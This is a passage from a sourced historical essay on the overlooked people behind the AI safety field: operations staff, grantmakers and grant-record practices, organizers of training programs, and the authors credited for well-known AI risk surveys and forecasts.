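Most of these witnesses had senior jobs or worked closely with someone famous. A wider group met in April 2022, when operations staff from roughly 8 to 12 effective altruist organizations held a session about what was wrong with their jobs. *Some problems in operations at EA orgs*, the published summary, describes the contributors as "a dozen ops staff". They split into groups and listed problems, then formed new groups to propose solutions to the main ones. Four themes emerged:

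- **Knowledge management:** Organizations had poor systems for keeping and sharing what staff knew, so people were always "putting out fires". Problems with processes and systems came up four times, the highest tally of the session.
- **Unrealistic expectations:** Managers expected too much in too little time and wanted staff to be always on call. Lack of capacity came up twice.
- **Delegation:** Staff did tasks for which they were overqualified (raised three times) or that weren't appropriate for them (twice). Examples included refilling drinks and "translating" emails for busier people.
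- **Respect:** Lack of appreciation or respect came up three times. Some staff weren't invited to retreats, and some felt that employers assumed they had no interest in the organization's subject.

Participants also complained twice about having little influence over decisions and twice about knowing too little of their organization's strategy. Their proposals included inviting operations staff to decision-making meetings, tracking the hours those staff saved for others, and making "the 'invisible' work visible", a phrase close to the sociologists' own.

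One complaint was that "recognition only comes when things go wrong". The number of people who made it isn't given, so it may have come from one person, but 80,000 Hours had independently observed that people take good operations work for granted, while mistakes are obvious and annoy everyone. Shapin's technicians also appear in the record mostly because of mishaps. A historian who relies on complaints and anecdotes will overestimate how often this work went wrong. For example, FHI's published history includes the uncanceled SIM card, but nobody recorded the visits when the guest's phone worked.

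The session can't show how common any of these problems were. According to the summary, the tallies are estimates and nobody voted systematically on each item. Organizations building the effective altruism movement were overrepresented, and so to a lesser degree were those concerned with the long-term future, which include much of AI safety. Participants were there to find things to improve, so complaints were to be expected, and they weren't comparing their jobs with similar ones elsewhere. They may also have been unhappier than their colleagues, or more interested in the profession, and people who had already quit weren't there. Even if each mention of disrespect came from a different person, that would be three people out of about twelve, from organizations the summary doesn't name. It is reasonable to conclude that some operations staff felt invisible in 2022, but not that most people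 in AI safety operations did, and still less that their predecessors did in 2005.

### Whether someone else could have done the work

The main objection to giving administrators more space in the history is that they are easier to replace than researchers. If one of FHI's administrators had never applied, the institute would have hired another, but very few people could have written *Superintelligence*.

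In March 2018, 80,000 Hours published a long reply, originally titled "Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism". It relied on a 2017 survey in which leaders of effective altruist organizations identified the skills they needed most. In the combined scores for the needs of their own organizations and of the whole movement, operations scored 23, the same as technical expertise in machine learning and AI. Management and generalist research scored 33 each.

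The leaders also estimated what recent hires were worth in donations, allowing for the chance of hiring someone else. Those figures covered all kinds of staff, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers specifically about operations. Kyle Scott, a former FHI assistant who had become a manager at another nonprofit, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that a typical project manager at FHI raised about $1 million in grants a year.

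These numbers are rough guesses, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, from people who managed operations staff and wanted more of them. The grant income also depended on having researchers whom funders wanted to support. The survey is better evidence, but it covers 2017, when funding was growing faster than organizations could hire. It has little bearing on whether administrators were scarce when FHI had a handful of employees.

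The organizations may also have created the shortage themselves. 80,000 Hours argued that almost all operations staff should fit in with effective altruism, because they make many decisions that depend on an organization's values and because people who don't share the movement's interests tend to leave. An employer who recruits mainly from a small movement full of philosophers and programmers will find few administrators. One commenter on *Some problems in operations at EA orgs* made this point, writing that good operations people with outside experience weren't so hard to find. Singh thought outsiders could fill some roles but that senior staff had to share the mission, and she admitted that she didn't really know the best approach.

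Pay is a simpler explanation for part of the shortage. Ó hÉigeartaigh told 80,000 Hours that a university project manager needs roughly the same skills as one in business, but that universities fix the salary and companies pay more. On this account, there were many suitable people but universities couldn't attract enough of them, so a more skilled person who accepted the lower salary was hard to replace.

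Within months of the 2018 article, another 80,000 Hours podcast episode, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, discussed what the article had got wrong. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, written by someone who worked in the field, later noted that people in effective altruism were discussing operations careers less than they had a couple of years before. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* has again called operations work a significant bottleneck, this time specifically in AI safety. The jobs that are hard to fill are now mostly senior ones, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. This is consistent with the objection for junior posts, and suggests that replaceability varies too much with seniority and period for a general answer.

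FHI survived the departure of most of its operations team, which suggests that it could do without particular people for a while. But it survived because Singh worked extreme hours, and some things didn't get done. She estimated that she freed about an hour of Bostrom's time a day, and more than eight hours a day across all the researchers, but she called the figures for Bostrom "wishy washy". She also said that nobody knows what disasters would have happened without an operations team, and that the answer may be "possibly nothing".

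One FHI member, quoted anonymously by Sandberg, argued that the institute's success depended on rare people and an unusual intellectual culture, and doubted that management explained it. A "random administrator or manager" who copied FHI's structure would achieve little, this person argued. But the same member thought that shielding such people from other constraints could help them, and at FHI much of the shielding was the administrators' job. Sandberg adds that most of the really successful operations people joined in the institute's discussions and paper-writing. Snyder-Beattie, for example, was the lead author of a paper on the natural rate of human extinction. An ordinary office manager could have done part of his work, but probably not all of it.

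There is therefore a strong case for explaining the roles of most FHI administrators, but a weaker one for claiming that nobody else could have filled them. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the most likely exception. The Cambridge center's founders all had other careers, and he was one of very few people in 2012 who already knew how to run an institute on the same unusual subject. Letters between the founders might show whether they had anyone else in mind, and how long the center would have had to wait without him.

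## Grant and program records: grantmakers and community organizers

Somebody at Open Philanthropy had to recommend the 2018 grant that FHI's administrators later struggled to spend. Grantmakers, often called program officers or fund managers, investigate and recommend grants of other people's money. Their work is better documented than payroll or visa work because most funders publish lists of their grants. But the lists often omit who made the decision, and who organized the courses, camps and conferences that some of the money paid for.

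### How a grant is made

A typical grant goes through five stages, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*:

1. An investigator, usually a program officer, finds a promising person or organization, has a first conversation with them and writes a short note for senior colleagues.
2. If the colleagues are interested, the investigator examines the plan, the budget and the likely problems. This usually takes one to three months, and about 20 hours of the applicant's time.
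3. The investigator recommends the grant in a longer write-up. Managers and senior leaders often decide within two weeks.
4. A separate grants team collects the paperwork and sends a formal recommendation to whichever body will pay, such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. That body does its own legal checks and approves the grant.
5. The investigator asks about progress, commonly every six months, and investigates again if the grant is up for renewal.

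The real choice comes before the fourth stage, where the legal decision is made, since more than 99.5% of the grants that passed the third stage have been funded. Helen Toner, later known as a member of OpenAI's board, managed this process in Open Philanthropy's early years. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, she wrote that senior staff hoped eventually to trust investigators enough to check only one or two claims per grant.

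By March 2017 Open Philanthropy had formalized this trust in a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needed only basic checks. A program officer could therefore direct up to half of a large budget to projects that senior staff weren't convinced by.

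The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants for AI safety from 2017 until it closed in 2026, relied on part-time managers who mostly had other jobs in the field. Its sister fund worked in a similar way. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one manager assesses each application and scores it from -5 to +5, then other managers add their scores. An application succeeds if its average score is above about 2.5 to 3.

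The legal stage mattered more at the smaller fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants that went ahead and two that the managers recommended but the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, did not approve. One did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The Centre later rejected a revised version as outside the fund's scope, and a donor funded it instead. A private donor funded the other before the Centre had reached a decision.

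Other staff do the ordinary, invisible work that keeps the system running. A grants associate at Coefficient Giving describes doing a monthly "data integrity check" of the internal records, which helps the team pay multi-year grants on time.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the grant that followed

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute was less than a year old, and Open Philanthropy later that year described it as an "all-volunteer organization". So volunteers organized the conference, presumably including some or all of the five founders. Open Philanthropy was impressed by how quickly they did it and by who came, but it didn't name any of the volunteers.

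After the conference, Elon Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute then invited research proposals, planning to award about $6 million. Open Philanthropy considered this the first call for proposals aimed explicitly at getting mainstream academics to work on AI safety. The conference probably helped secure the money, though Musk was already worried about AI and might have given it anyway.

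Open Philanthropy's contribution is one of the best-documented early grants in the field. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser. They found more good proposals than $6 million could pay for. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million more, and in late June its representatives attended the meeting where the review panel chose which proposals to fund. The final grant of $1,186,000, together with Musk's money, funded 37 projects out of nearly 300 applications.

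Lempel also helped to rework project budgets so that more of them ran for three years. The institute had to pay out Musk's money at $2 million a year for three years, so every shorter project would have left part of the later budget unused. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about ten projects would have lost some of their value without these changes. Lempel also passed on complaints from applicants who didn't understand the rules on overhead costs, and the institute changed some of its communications as a result.

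Amodei argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and ten of them advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that these ten would not have advanced without him. Four eventually got grants.

About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to add money. In their first year, six of the eight went fairly well and two made less progress than expected. By April 2017, the competition as a whole had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought its own money had added little to those totals, since the competition would have gone ahead without it. It had also become more worried that researchers might relabel existing work as AI safety to win grants. Lempel thought the outcome justified the money but was less sure it justified his time.

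This is unusually frank for a funder's report on itself, so the dependence is easier to judge than in most cases. Some projects needed Lempel and Amodei, but the field's first big grant competition depended instead on the volunteers in Puerto Rico and the people who ran the competition. One of the latter was Daniel Dewey, who helped the institute administer it and later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Dewey's name survives because his later employer wrote the update. The volunteers had no such employer, so the grant record contains more about the funder's staff than about the people who put on the conference.

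Open Philanthropy eventually paid for the work of organizing. In 2017 it gave the institute $100,000, mainly to help it run another call for proposals, and named Nick Beckstead as the grant's investigator.

### How the investigators' names disappeared

At first, Open Philanthropy's program officers wrote a single document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that other staff now wrote the public version and that the organization would no longer explain every grant in detail. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about AI risk that only outlined the reasoning. He also worried about harassment and about readers seeing the organization as alarmist or hostile to technology.

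According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, its communications team drafts the text and the investigator approves it. For some years, grant pages named the investigator, with a note that this person had reviewed the page but not written it, and did not name the writer.

Later grant records also left out the investigator's name. In 2020, Open Philanthropy named Dewey as the investigator of another grant to the Future of Life Institute. In 2021, it named Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of the Singularity Institute, as the investigator of a contract on AI governance research, and Beckstead as the investigator of a $9.42 million grant to Redwood Research, a new organization working on AI alignment. But when Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $10.7 million in August 2022, it published three sentences about the grant and didn't name an investigator. It also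 didn't name one for its $1,538,000 grant to the training program MATS a few months later, and Good Ventures didn't name one for its $25.6 million grant to the course provider BlueDot Impact in 2025.

A handful of pages suggest that the change came between 2021 and August 2022, but they are too few to establish the date. The earlier practice had exceptions. For a 2020 grant of $450,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, Open Philanthropy listed the "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" as the investigator, and the committee's combined judgments set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* says that pages are short partly because clear writing takes staff time. That is a good reason to omit three pages of argument, but a weaker reason to omit a name, which takes up one line.

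In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individuals who received grants, and removed some names from older pages. In Trouillot's scheme, this silence enters when people assemble the archive, because the source existed and its owner edited it. Privacy may well justify the change, but historians of the field's lesser-known people lose evidence, since the record of a small grant may be the only public trace of a year's work.

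### Hidden credit and hidden power

Anonymity can deprive grantmakers of credit. *Closing the LTFF*, the 2026 announcement by a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, attributes the fund's record mostly to "particular people's judgement". This was the main reason for closing the fund rather than handing its name to a new team. If the announcement is right about the record, a history that credits "the fund" with discovering a researcher leaves out most of the explanation.

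But program officers differ from the administrators at FHI because people who need grants have every reason to find out who they are. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* introduces the program officer Max Nadeau and the chief of staff Ben Bateman as mentors, with short biographies. Muehlhauser has written about his grantmaking under his own name. Most of these people are known in the field but not to the public, and they have a great deal of influence over who works in it.

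So their anonymity also makes them harder to hold to account. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, looked at the largest grant in each of the funder's 30 focus areas, only some of which concern AI. These grants averaged $14.2 million, and 23 of the 30 had explanations one paragraph long. One commenter replied that outsiders would find errors in any longer analysis and treat them as proof of incompetence. Others pointed to GiveWell, which publishes its calculations, has revised them after criticism and is still well regarded. The GiveWell argument seems stronger, although GiveWell exists to advise the public and Open Philanthropy mostly advised two donors.

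In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report, each manager explained grants under their own name, so readers could consider that manager's personal ties and doubts when judging a grant. Alex Zhu, recommending $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan, disclosed that the two had founded a software company together. Oliver Habryka recommended the same amount for Alex Turner, though he doubted that Turner's line of research would achieve much, and explained that he was relying on other researchers' opinions.

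Readers could also argue with the write-ups. One complained that Habryka had to defend 14 of them against nitpicking and sometimes rude comments, and feared that this would discourage such reports. Habryka noted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) that the next year's write-ups were shorter, but he blamed the pandemic and his decision to spend less time on the fund. The number of grants also grew. In the discussion of Grilo's post, the fund manager Linchuan Zhang wrote that the fund was making about 200 grants a year and that giving detailed reasoning had been feasible when a round had only 27.

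In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, twelve evaluators estimated how useful more money would be to each applicant, and Jaan Tallinn, who supplied the money, decided how far to defer to each of them. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of the evaluators, while the other three chose to remain anonymous. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were evaluators on the Main Track, and the round's recommendations for MIRI totaled $1,607,000. Because their names are public, anyone can check that their track accounted for only $46,000 of this. The rest came from the three evaluators on the Freedom Track, one of whom is anonymous. There is no reason to suspect that person of a conflict of interest, but outsiders can't check whether one exists.

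The best reasons for secrecy apply mainly to grantees. Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees live under governments that target charity workers. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) reported that 25 grantees had asked for anonymity and another 13 had asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants. Someone who gets a few thousand dollars to study for six months has a stronger claim to privacy than someone who recommends $10 million in grants.

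So most program officers are powerful but out of public view, which is different from being overlooked. Grants associates and the anonymous writers of grant pages are more like the administrators at FHI, since they have neither credit nor much power.

### The people who ran the training programs

Grant lists also help identify community organizers, especially early ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report records $17,900 for Alex Lintz, who was planning a two-day workshop on careers in AI governance with collaborators in Zürich. It also mentions Orpheus Lummis, who had organized an informal AI safety conference just after NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Few histories of the field would include either event, but people often enter a small field through meetings like these.

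The same report includes $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, where aspiring researchers work on projects in teams. The money went through Johannes Heidecke, one of its organizers. Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen were among the others who started the camp in 2018. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the camp, all from the Freedom Track and none from the Main or Fairness Tracks. It recommended $289,000 for MATS, all from the Main Track. Some evaluators may have recommended nothing because they expected colleagues to fund the program, but the split suggests that a program's survival can depend on which few people evaluate it.

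AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course with regular group discussions, had a clearer division of labor. Richard Ngo, who compiled the list of founders discussed earlier, wrote the curriculum. Dewi Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and Will Saunter built the organization that ran the course and later became BlueDot Impact. The course needed the curriculum, but most participants also needed someone to sort them into groups, find facilitators and keep the sessions going. A reader who finds the curriculum online will see Ngo's contribution much more easily than theirs.

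MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, began in 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group. Its early organizers included Oliver Zhang, Victor Warlop and Ryan Kidd. Open Philanthropy's page on the third cohort describes the talks, workshops and mentorship but doesn't name these organizers. It shows that the money went through AI Safety Support, another nonprofit. For a later round, Open Philanthropy paid $2,641,368 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which existed partly to do such administrative work for other groups.

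The organizers also depended on one another. Kidd has said that he would probably have struggled to make the connections MATS needed to grow without a workshop held in the winter of 2021–22 by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. He was in a position to know, though he can't be sure what he would have managed without it.

### Ryan Kidd's argument about status

In late 2025 Kidd argued that AI safety undervalues people who found and build organizations compared with researchers and prolific writers. He disclosed a conflict of interest, since he is a founder and field-builder, and described the argument as "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked. He also credited ChatGPT as a co-author, whereas some grant pages do not credit the people who drafted them.

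Kidd's main evidence comes from MATS. Applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers put to work was growing only 25% a year. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which requires annual growth of about 33% to 78%. At 25%, it would become only six times larger. He concluded that the field was short of organizations to train and employ people, and therefore of founders.

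Kidd thinks low status explains part of that shortage. Effective altruism and the LessWrong community grew up among academics and individual programmers, and they admire original research more than the ability to coordinate people. Their worry about catastrophe also attracts cautious, theoretical people, who aren't the obvious ones to start companies. Kidd adds that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations, and that the 80,000 Hours podcast mostly interviews founders who also do research. The podcast interviewed Tanya Singh about operations in 2018, but as an administrator rather than a founder, so the interview is only weak evidence against his claim.

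Many of the successful founders he lists, including Beth Barnes, Dan Hendrycks and Yudkowsky, work in research-heavy roles. Some founders originate ideas, others create organizations, and a few, like Yudkowsky, do both. Most histories of the field blur this distinction. Brian Atkins lost credit as a co-founder, and Ngo's list consists mostly of thinkers. Both facts fit the bias Kidd describes.

Kidd answers three objections. The first is that the field has too few good ideas to employ many more people. He thinks that several research programs could absorb them, and that a real shortage of ideas would be a reason to bring in more people from outside. The second is that fast growth would lower the quality of the field. Kidd replies that research grants and advanced programs can keep standards high, though he admits that he doesn't really understand this worry. The third is that great founders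 succeed without help. Kidd points out that the startup incubator Y Combinator has produced some great companies.

His second reply is the least convincing, because high standards at a late stage protect the quality of research but don't help the people turned away. A critic who has done both research and field-building described meeting people who had finished BlueDot's course and found no realistic next step. Some lost interest in the field because they felt the courses had promised more than they delivered. The critic compared the reasoning behind such programs to a pyramid scheme, in which recruiting two people like yourself doubles your impact, but if everyone does this, nobody works on the problem itself.

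Kidd's numbers are consistent with both his argument and this criticism. When applications grow faster than places, the field may need more founders, or it may be recruiting too many people. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence about what rejected applicants do next, and about whether new organizations do useful research or mainly recruit and train. The critic suggests that field-builders spend time as researchers first, so that they know what they are sending people into. If the critic is right, research experience may be a real qualification for a founder rather than just a source of prestige.

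Funding also complicates the claim about low status. BlueDot's $25.6 million grant in 2025 was larger than Redwood's 2021 and 2022 funding combined. BlueDot now gives seed grants for new organizations and projects, and has awarded $1.5 million across 19 grants. BlueDot's *Programs* advertises a week in San Francisco for people who want to try being founders. MATS has a "Founding and Field-Building" track, with grantmakers from Coefficient Giving among its mentors. Funders evidently value this work, whatever researchers think of it. But the arrangement also lends some support to the worry that field-building is self-perpetuating, since funders pay for programs that prepare people to start more organizations for funders to support.

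### Who counts as the workforce

According to an estimate published in September 2025, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, but the short histories of the field are mostly about researchers and writers.

But "non-technical" here mostly means policy, governance and advocacy. The count classified organizations by subject rather than individuals by what they did, so an accountant at a technical research organization counted as technical. The technical total also included an estimated 20 people at MATS, whose staff mainly run a training program, and 18 at Constellation, a Berkeley research center that hosts people from other organizations. The figures therefore don't measure how many people worked in operations or how that number had changed.

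Both lists also left out BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all did much to build the field. Open Philanthropy was listed under "research", with 15 people. The compiler had used an AI research tool to find organizations and estimated staff numbers from their websites, and he offered to add any that readers suggested. The omissions were probably accidental, but they support Kidd's complaint, because a major course provider was missing even though MATS had supplied some of the data.

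Readers found both overcounting and omissions. A staff member at a Cambridge center listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader pointed out that many academics work on AI safety without calling it that or belonging to a specialist organization, and that the lists probably missed Chinese research institutes. He expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting and suggested calling the total "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". The compiler agreed that this was what he had measured.

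Unpaid work is even harder to include, because organizations' websites usually list staff, while volunteers come and go. Someone who counted only paid jobs at the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, the month of the Puerto Rico conference, would have found none.

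## Survey and forecasting reports: who produced the field's best-known numbers

The best-known number in AI safety is probably 5%, the median probability that AI researchers gave to advanced AI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, such as human extinction. Like the workforce estimate, it depends on choices that particular people made. It comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times. Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI and has received funding from MIRI.

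### What it takes to survey AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how its authors ran the 2023 survey, the largest with published results. They collected about 21,800 names from a year's papers at five leading AI conferences and in one journal, then searched those papers and other sources for email addresses. They found 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 did not work.

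The team repeated most of the questions from earlier surveys to compare answers over time. They tested new questions on AI researchers and students. Grace explains in her October 2025 *FAQ*, a long reply to critics, that test-takers talked aloud about what they thought each question meant.

The wording of the questions greatly affected the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half estimated how many years until it was 10%, 50% or 90% likely. For AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 34 years and the second group's in 17. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so the team weighted them equally and got a combined date of 2047.

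On extinction, everyone answered the general question about "extremely bad" outcomes and then one of three narrower questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answers to the three narrower questions were 5%, 10% and 5%. The 10% was for catastrophe through loss of control, even though that can't be more likely than catastrophe from AI in general. Different people answered each version, so the difference may be noise, or people may find a specific story easier to believe.

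In a pilot, the team offered some researchers $50 to reply and others nothing. Those offered money replied much more often, so the team offered it to everyone. Grace describes the "miserable downside" of having to pay about 2,000 people across many countries and banking systems. Most people received an announcement, an invitation and four reminders within two weeks. The invitation didn't mention risk, to avoid attracting people already worried about it.

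Grace got response rates of 8–9% when she tested invitations in 2022, compared with about 17% after several reminders. She notes that this wasn't a careful experiment, but it suggests that about half the replies came from the reminders.

The raw answers also needed cleaning. Some people wrote "2033" where the survey asked for a number of years, and the team changed this to 10. They changed "never" to 100 million years. They also removed answers from 196 people whose responses implied that an event became less likely as more time passed. For the dates, they fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047. Other analysts might do this differently, and AI Impacts (2024) published a reanalysis in which Tom Adamczewski examines how to combine such forecasts.

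The 5% figure is a median, so it needed no curve-fitting and depends more on who replied and how the question was worded. About 85% of the people contacted didn't reply, which raises the worry that alarmed researchers produced the result. Grace has a good answer to this, which is that respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The concern about wording is harder to dismiss. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers a similar question and got a median of 2%, which people might now be quoting if that survey had become the famous one.

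### The authors of each survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and AI Impacts reported the second in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The medians in the table are for the "extremely bad" outcome.

| Survey | Contacted | Replies | Median | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 5% | Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang, Owain Evans |
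| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 5% | Katja Grace, Zach Stein-Perlman, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, John Salvatier |
| 2023 (preprint) | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | Katja Grace, Harlan Stewart, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler, Stephen Thomas, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, Jan Brauner, Richard Korzekwa |

The 2022 page gives the most detail about who did what. Grace and Weinstein-Raun ran the survey, Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Salvatier analyzed the data, and Stein-Perlman and Grace wrote the page. They had expected money from the FTX Future Fund, which had encouraged the project, but FTX went bankrupt and the money never came.

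Credit for the 2023 survey differs between the preprint and journal versions of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The preprint thanks Salvatier and Stein-Perlman for their help. The journal version of October 2025 lists them among its nine authors, probably because it also reports the 2022 survey, which both men had analyzed. The equal-contribution marks also changed, with Thomas losing his and Weinstein-Raun gaining one in the journal version.

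Names also drop out when other people cite the work. An online bibliography lists the 2022 survey under Grace, Weinstein-Raun and Stein-Perlman (2022), without Salvatier. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on another expert survey, cites the 2023 preprint with six of its seven authors, leaving out Korzekwa, who shared senior authorship with Grace and Brauner. These look like slips, and a reader who follows either citation will find the full list.

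A fourth survey took place in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked a forum for newer results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that hers "should be out soon". In May 2026, the newest post on the AI Impacts blog was still her October 2025 FAQ, in which she made the same promise. Until the results are published, there is no author list to credit the people who worked on the survey.

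### How news stories credited the 2023 survey

Many outlets reported the extinction result in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Grace as co-lead author and named AI Impacts as the organization behind the survey. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) quoted her as AI Impacts' lead researcher. New Scientist also quoted her but gave her affiliation as MIRI, in a passage that the news site OODA Loop reproduced.

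Other outlets were vaguer about who did the work. Gizmodo attributed it to "researchers from Berkeley and the University of Oxford" and credited a chart to Weinstein-Raun and Brauner. The Independent gave the paper's title in *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*, the text under a one-minute video. FOX 32 Chicago mentioned "a paper" in *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* and treated New Scientist as the paper's publisher.

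The table covers only the passages in which each story introduces the survey or discusses extinction, since these are what most readers will remember.

| Story | Authors | Organization | Other credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Grace | AI Impacts | none |
| IT Brew | Grace | AI Impacts | none |
| New Scientist, in OODA Loop | Grace | MIRI | none |
| Gizmodo | Weinstein-Raun and Brauner, for a chart | University of Oxford | "researchers from Berkeley" |
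| The Independent | none | none | paper's title |
| FOX 32 Chicago | none | none | "a paper" |

Grace appears in three of the six stories, but none mentions Stewart, Sandkühler, Thomas or Korzekwa, whom the preprint lists as equal contributors with her. Reporters usually quote one author, and Grace is a sensible choice because she has led the series from the start. But a historian who relied on these stories would conclude that she did the survey more or less alone.

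The Independent didn't name Grace, but it gave the paper's exact title, which is more useful for a search. Readers needed the title because the story misreported the result. It said 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad. In the paper, 58% put the chance at 5% or more, and the 48% refers only to respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

People inside the field also leave out the researchers' names. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, introduces the AI Impacts result as "a 2022 survey" and then quotes famous scientists by name, starting with Geoffrey Hinton. Yudkowsky's institute has funded AI Impacts, so unfamiliarity can't explain the omission. The page is meant to persuade the public, and most of its readers have heard of Hinton but not of Grace.

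In a copy of Wikipedia stored in May 2024, the entry for Katja Grace led to the article on MIRI, which mentioned AI Impacts but not Grace. The current article still describes AI Impacts as an initiative that MIRI funded and doesn't name her. Wikipedia generally requires substantial coverage of a person before giving them an article, and news stories about the survey quote Grace without being about her. That could justify her not having a biography, but it doesn't explain why a sentence about AI Impacts leaves out the person who leads its best-known project.

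### Who makes a forecast

Forecasting projects involve more roles than surveys do. Designers choose the subject, recruit participants and decide how to combine the answers. Question writers must define each event precisely enough for someone to judge later whether it happened. Forecasters supply the probabilities, and resolvers judge the outcomes.

The designers of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked three groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100: 88 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at prediction), 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risk, and 15 general experts on existential risk. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. The report's eleven authors are Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Zachary Jacobs, Molly Hickman, Rose Hadshar, Kayla Gamin, Taylor Smith, Bridget Williams, Tegan McCaslin, Stephen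 Thomas and Philip Tetlock. Grace and colleagues cite it as "Karger et al." and describe the forecasters only by group.

Designers arguably deserve most of the credit. In related work, Karger's team asked college graduates about extinction risk from AI in two ways. When the question included examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, the answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. That gap is far larger than the one between superforecasters and AI experts, though nobody seems to have replicated the result.

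In November 2025, a dispute arose over how the Forecasting Research Institute had interpreted answers to a survey question. The institute had asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. It then reported the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that these are different quantities, since a panelist could expect 23% of colleagues to choose a description without thinking it 23% likely to be true. The institute changed its report in response to this objection, which came from a reader with no formal role in the project.

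The institute also does this kind of work for other organizations. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters that METR and the institute ran together, so credit for the numbers belongs to the designers at both organizations and to the 18 forecasters.

The division of labor is harder to see on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for the arrival of human-level AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. They credit "Metaculus", not the person who wrote the question or the people who answered it. Journalists treat Grace and colleagues in much the same way, though it is hard to see how Grace and colleagues could have credited a crowd of forecasters individually in one line.

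Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, differs from the previous cases because it mostly analyzes data. It published *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. AI Digest ran the survey and members of the public made the predictions, so attributing the result to Epoch alone credits only one of the analysts.

AI systems now compete in Metaculus tournaments. When one does well, there may be no human forecaster to credit, only the people who built the system and those who trained its underlying model. People still have to write and resolve the questions. In a prediction market about the next AI Impacts survey, copied by Mantic (2024), an account marked with a robot symbol asked whether the 2023 results would settle the question. The question's creator decided to wait for the 2024 results and extended the deadline. As AI systems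 do more of the forecasting, such decisions become a larger share of the human contribution, and few people would think to record them.

### Whether other statistics keep their authors' names

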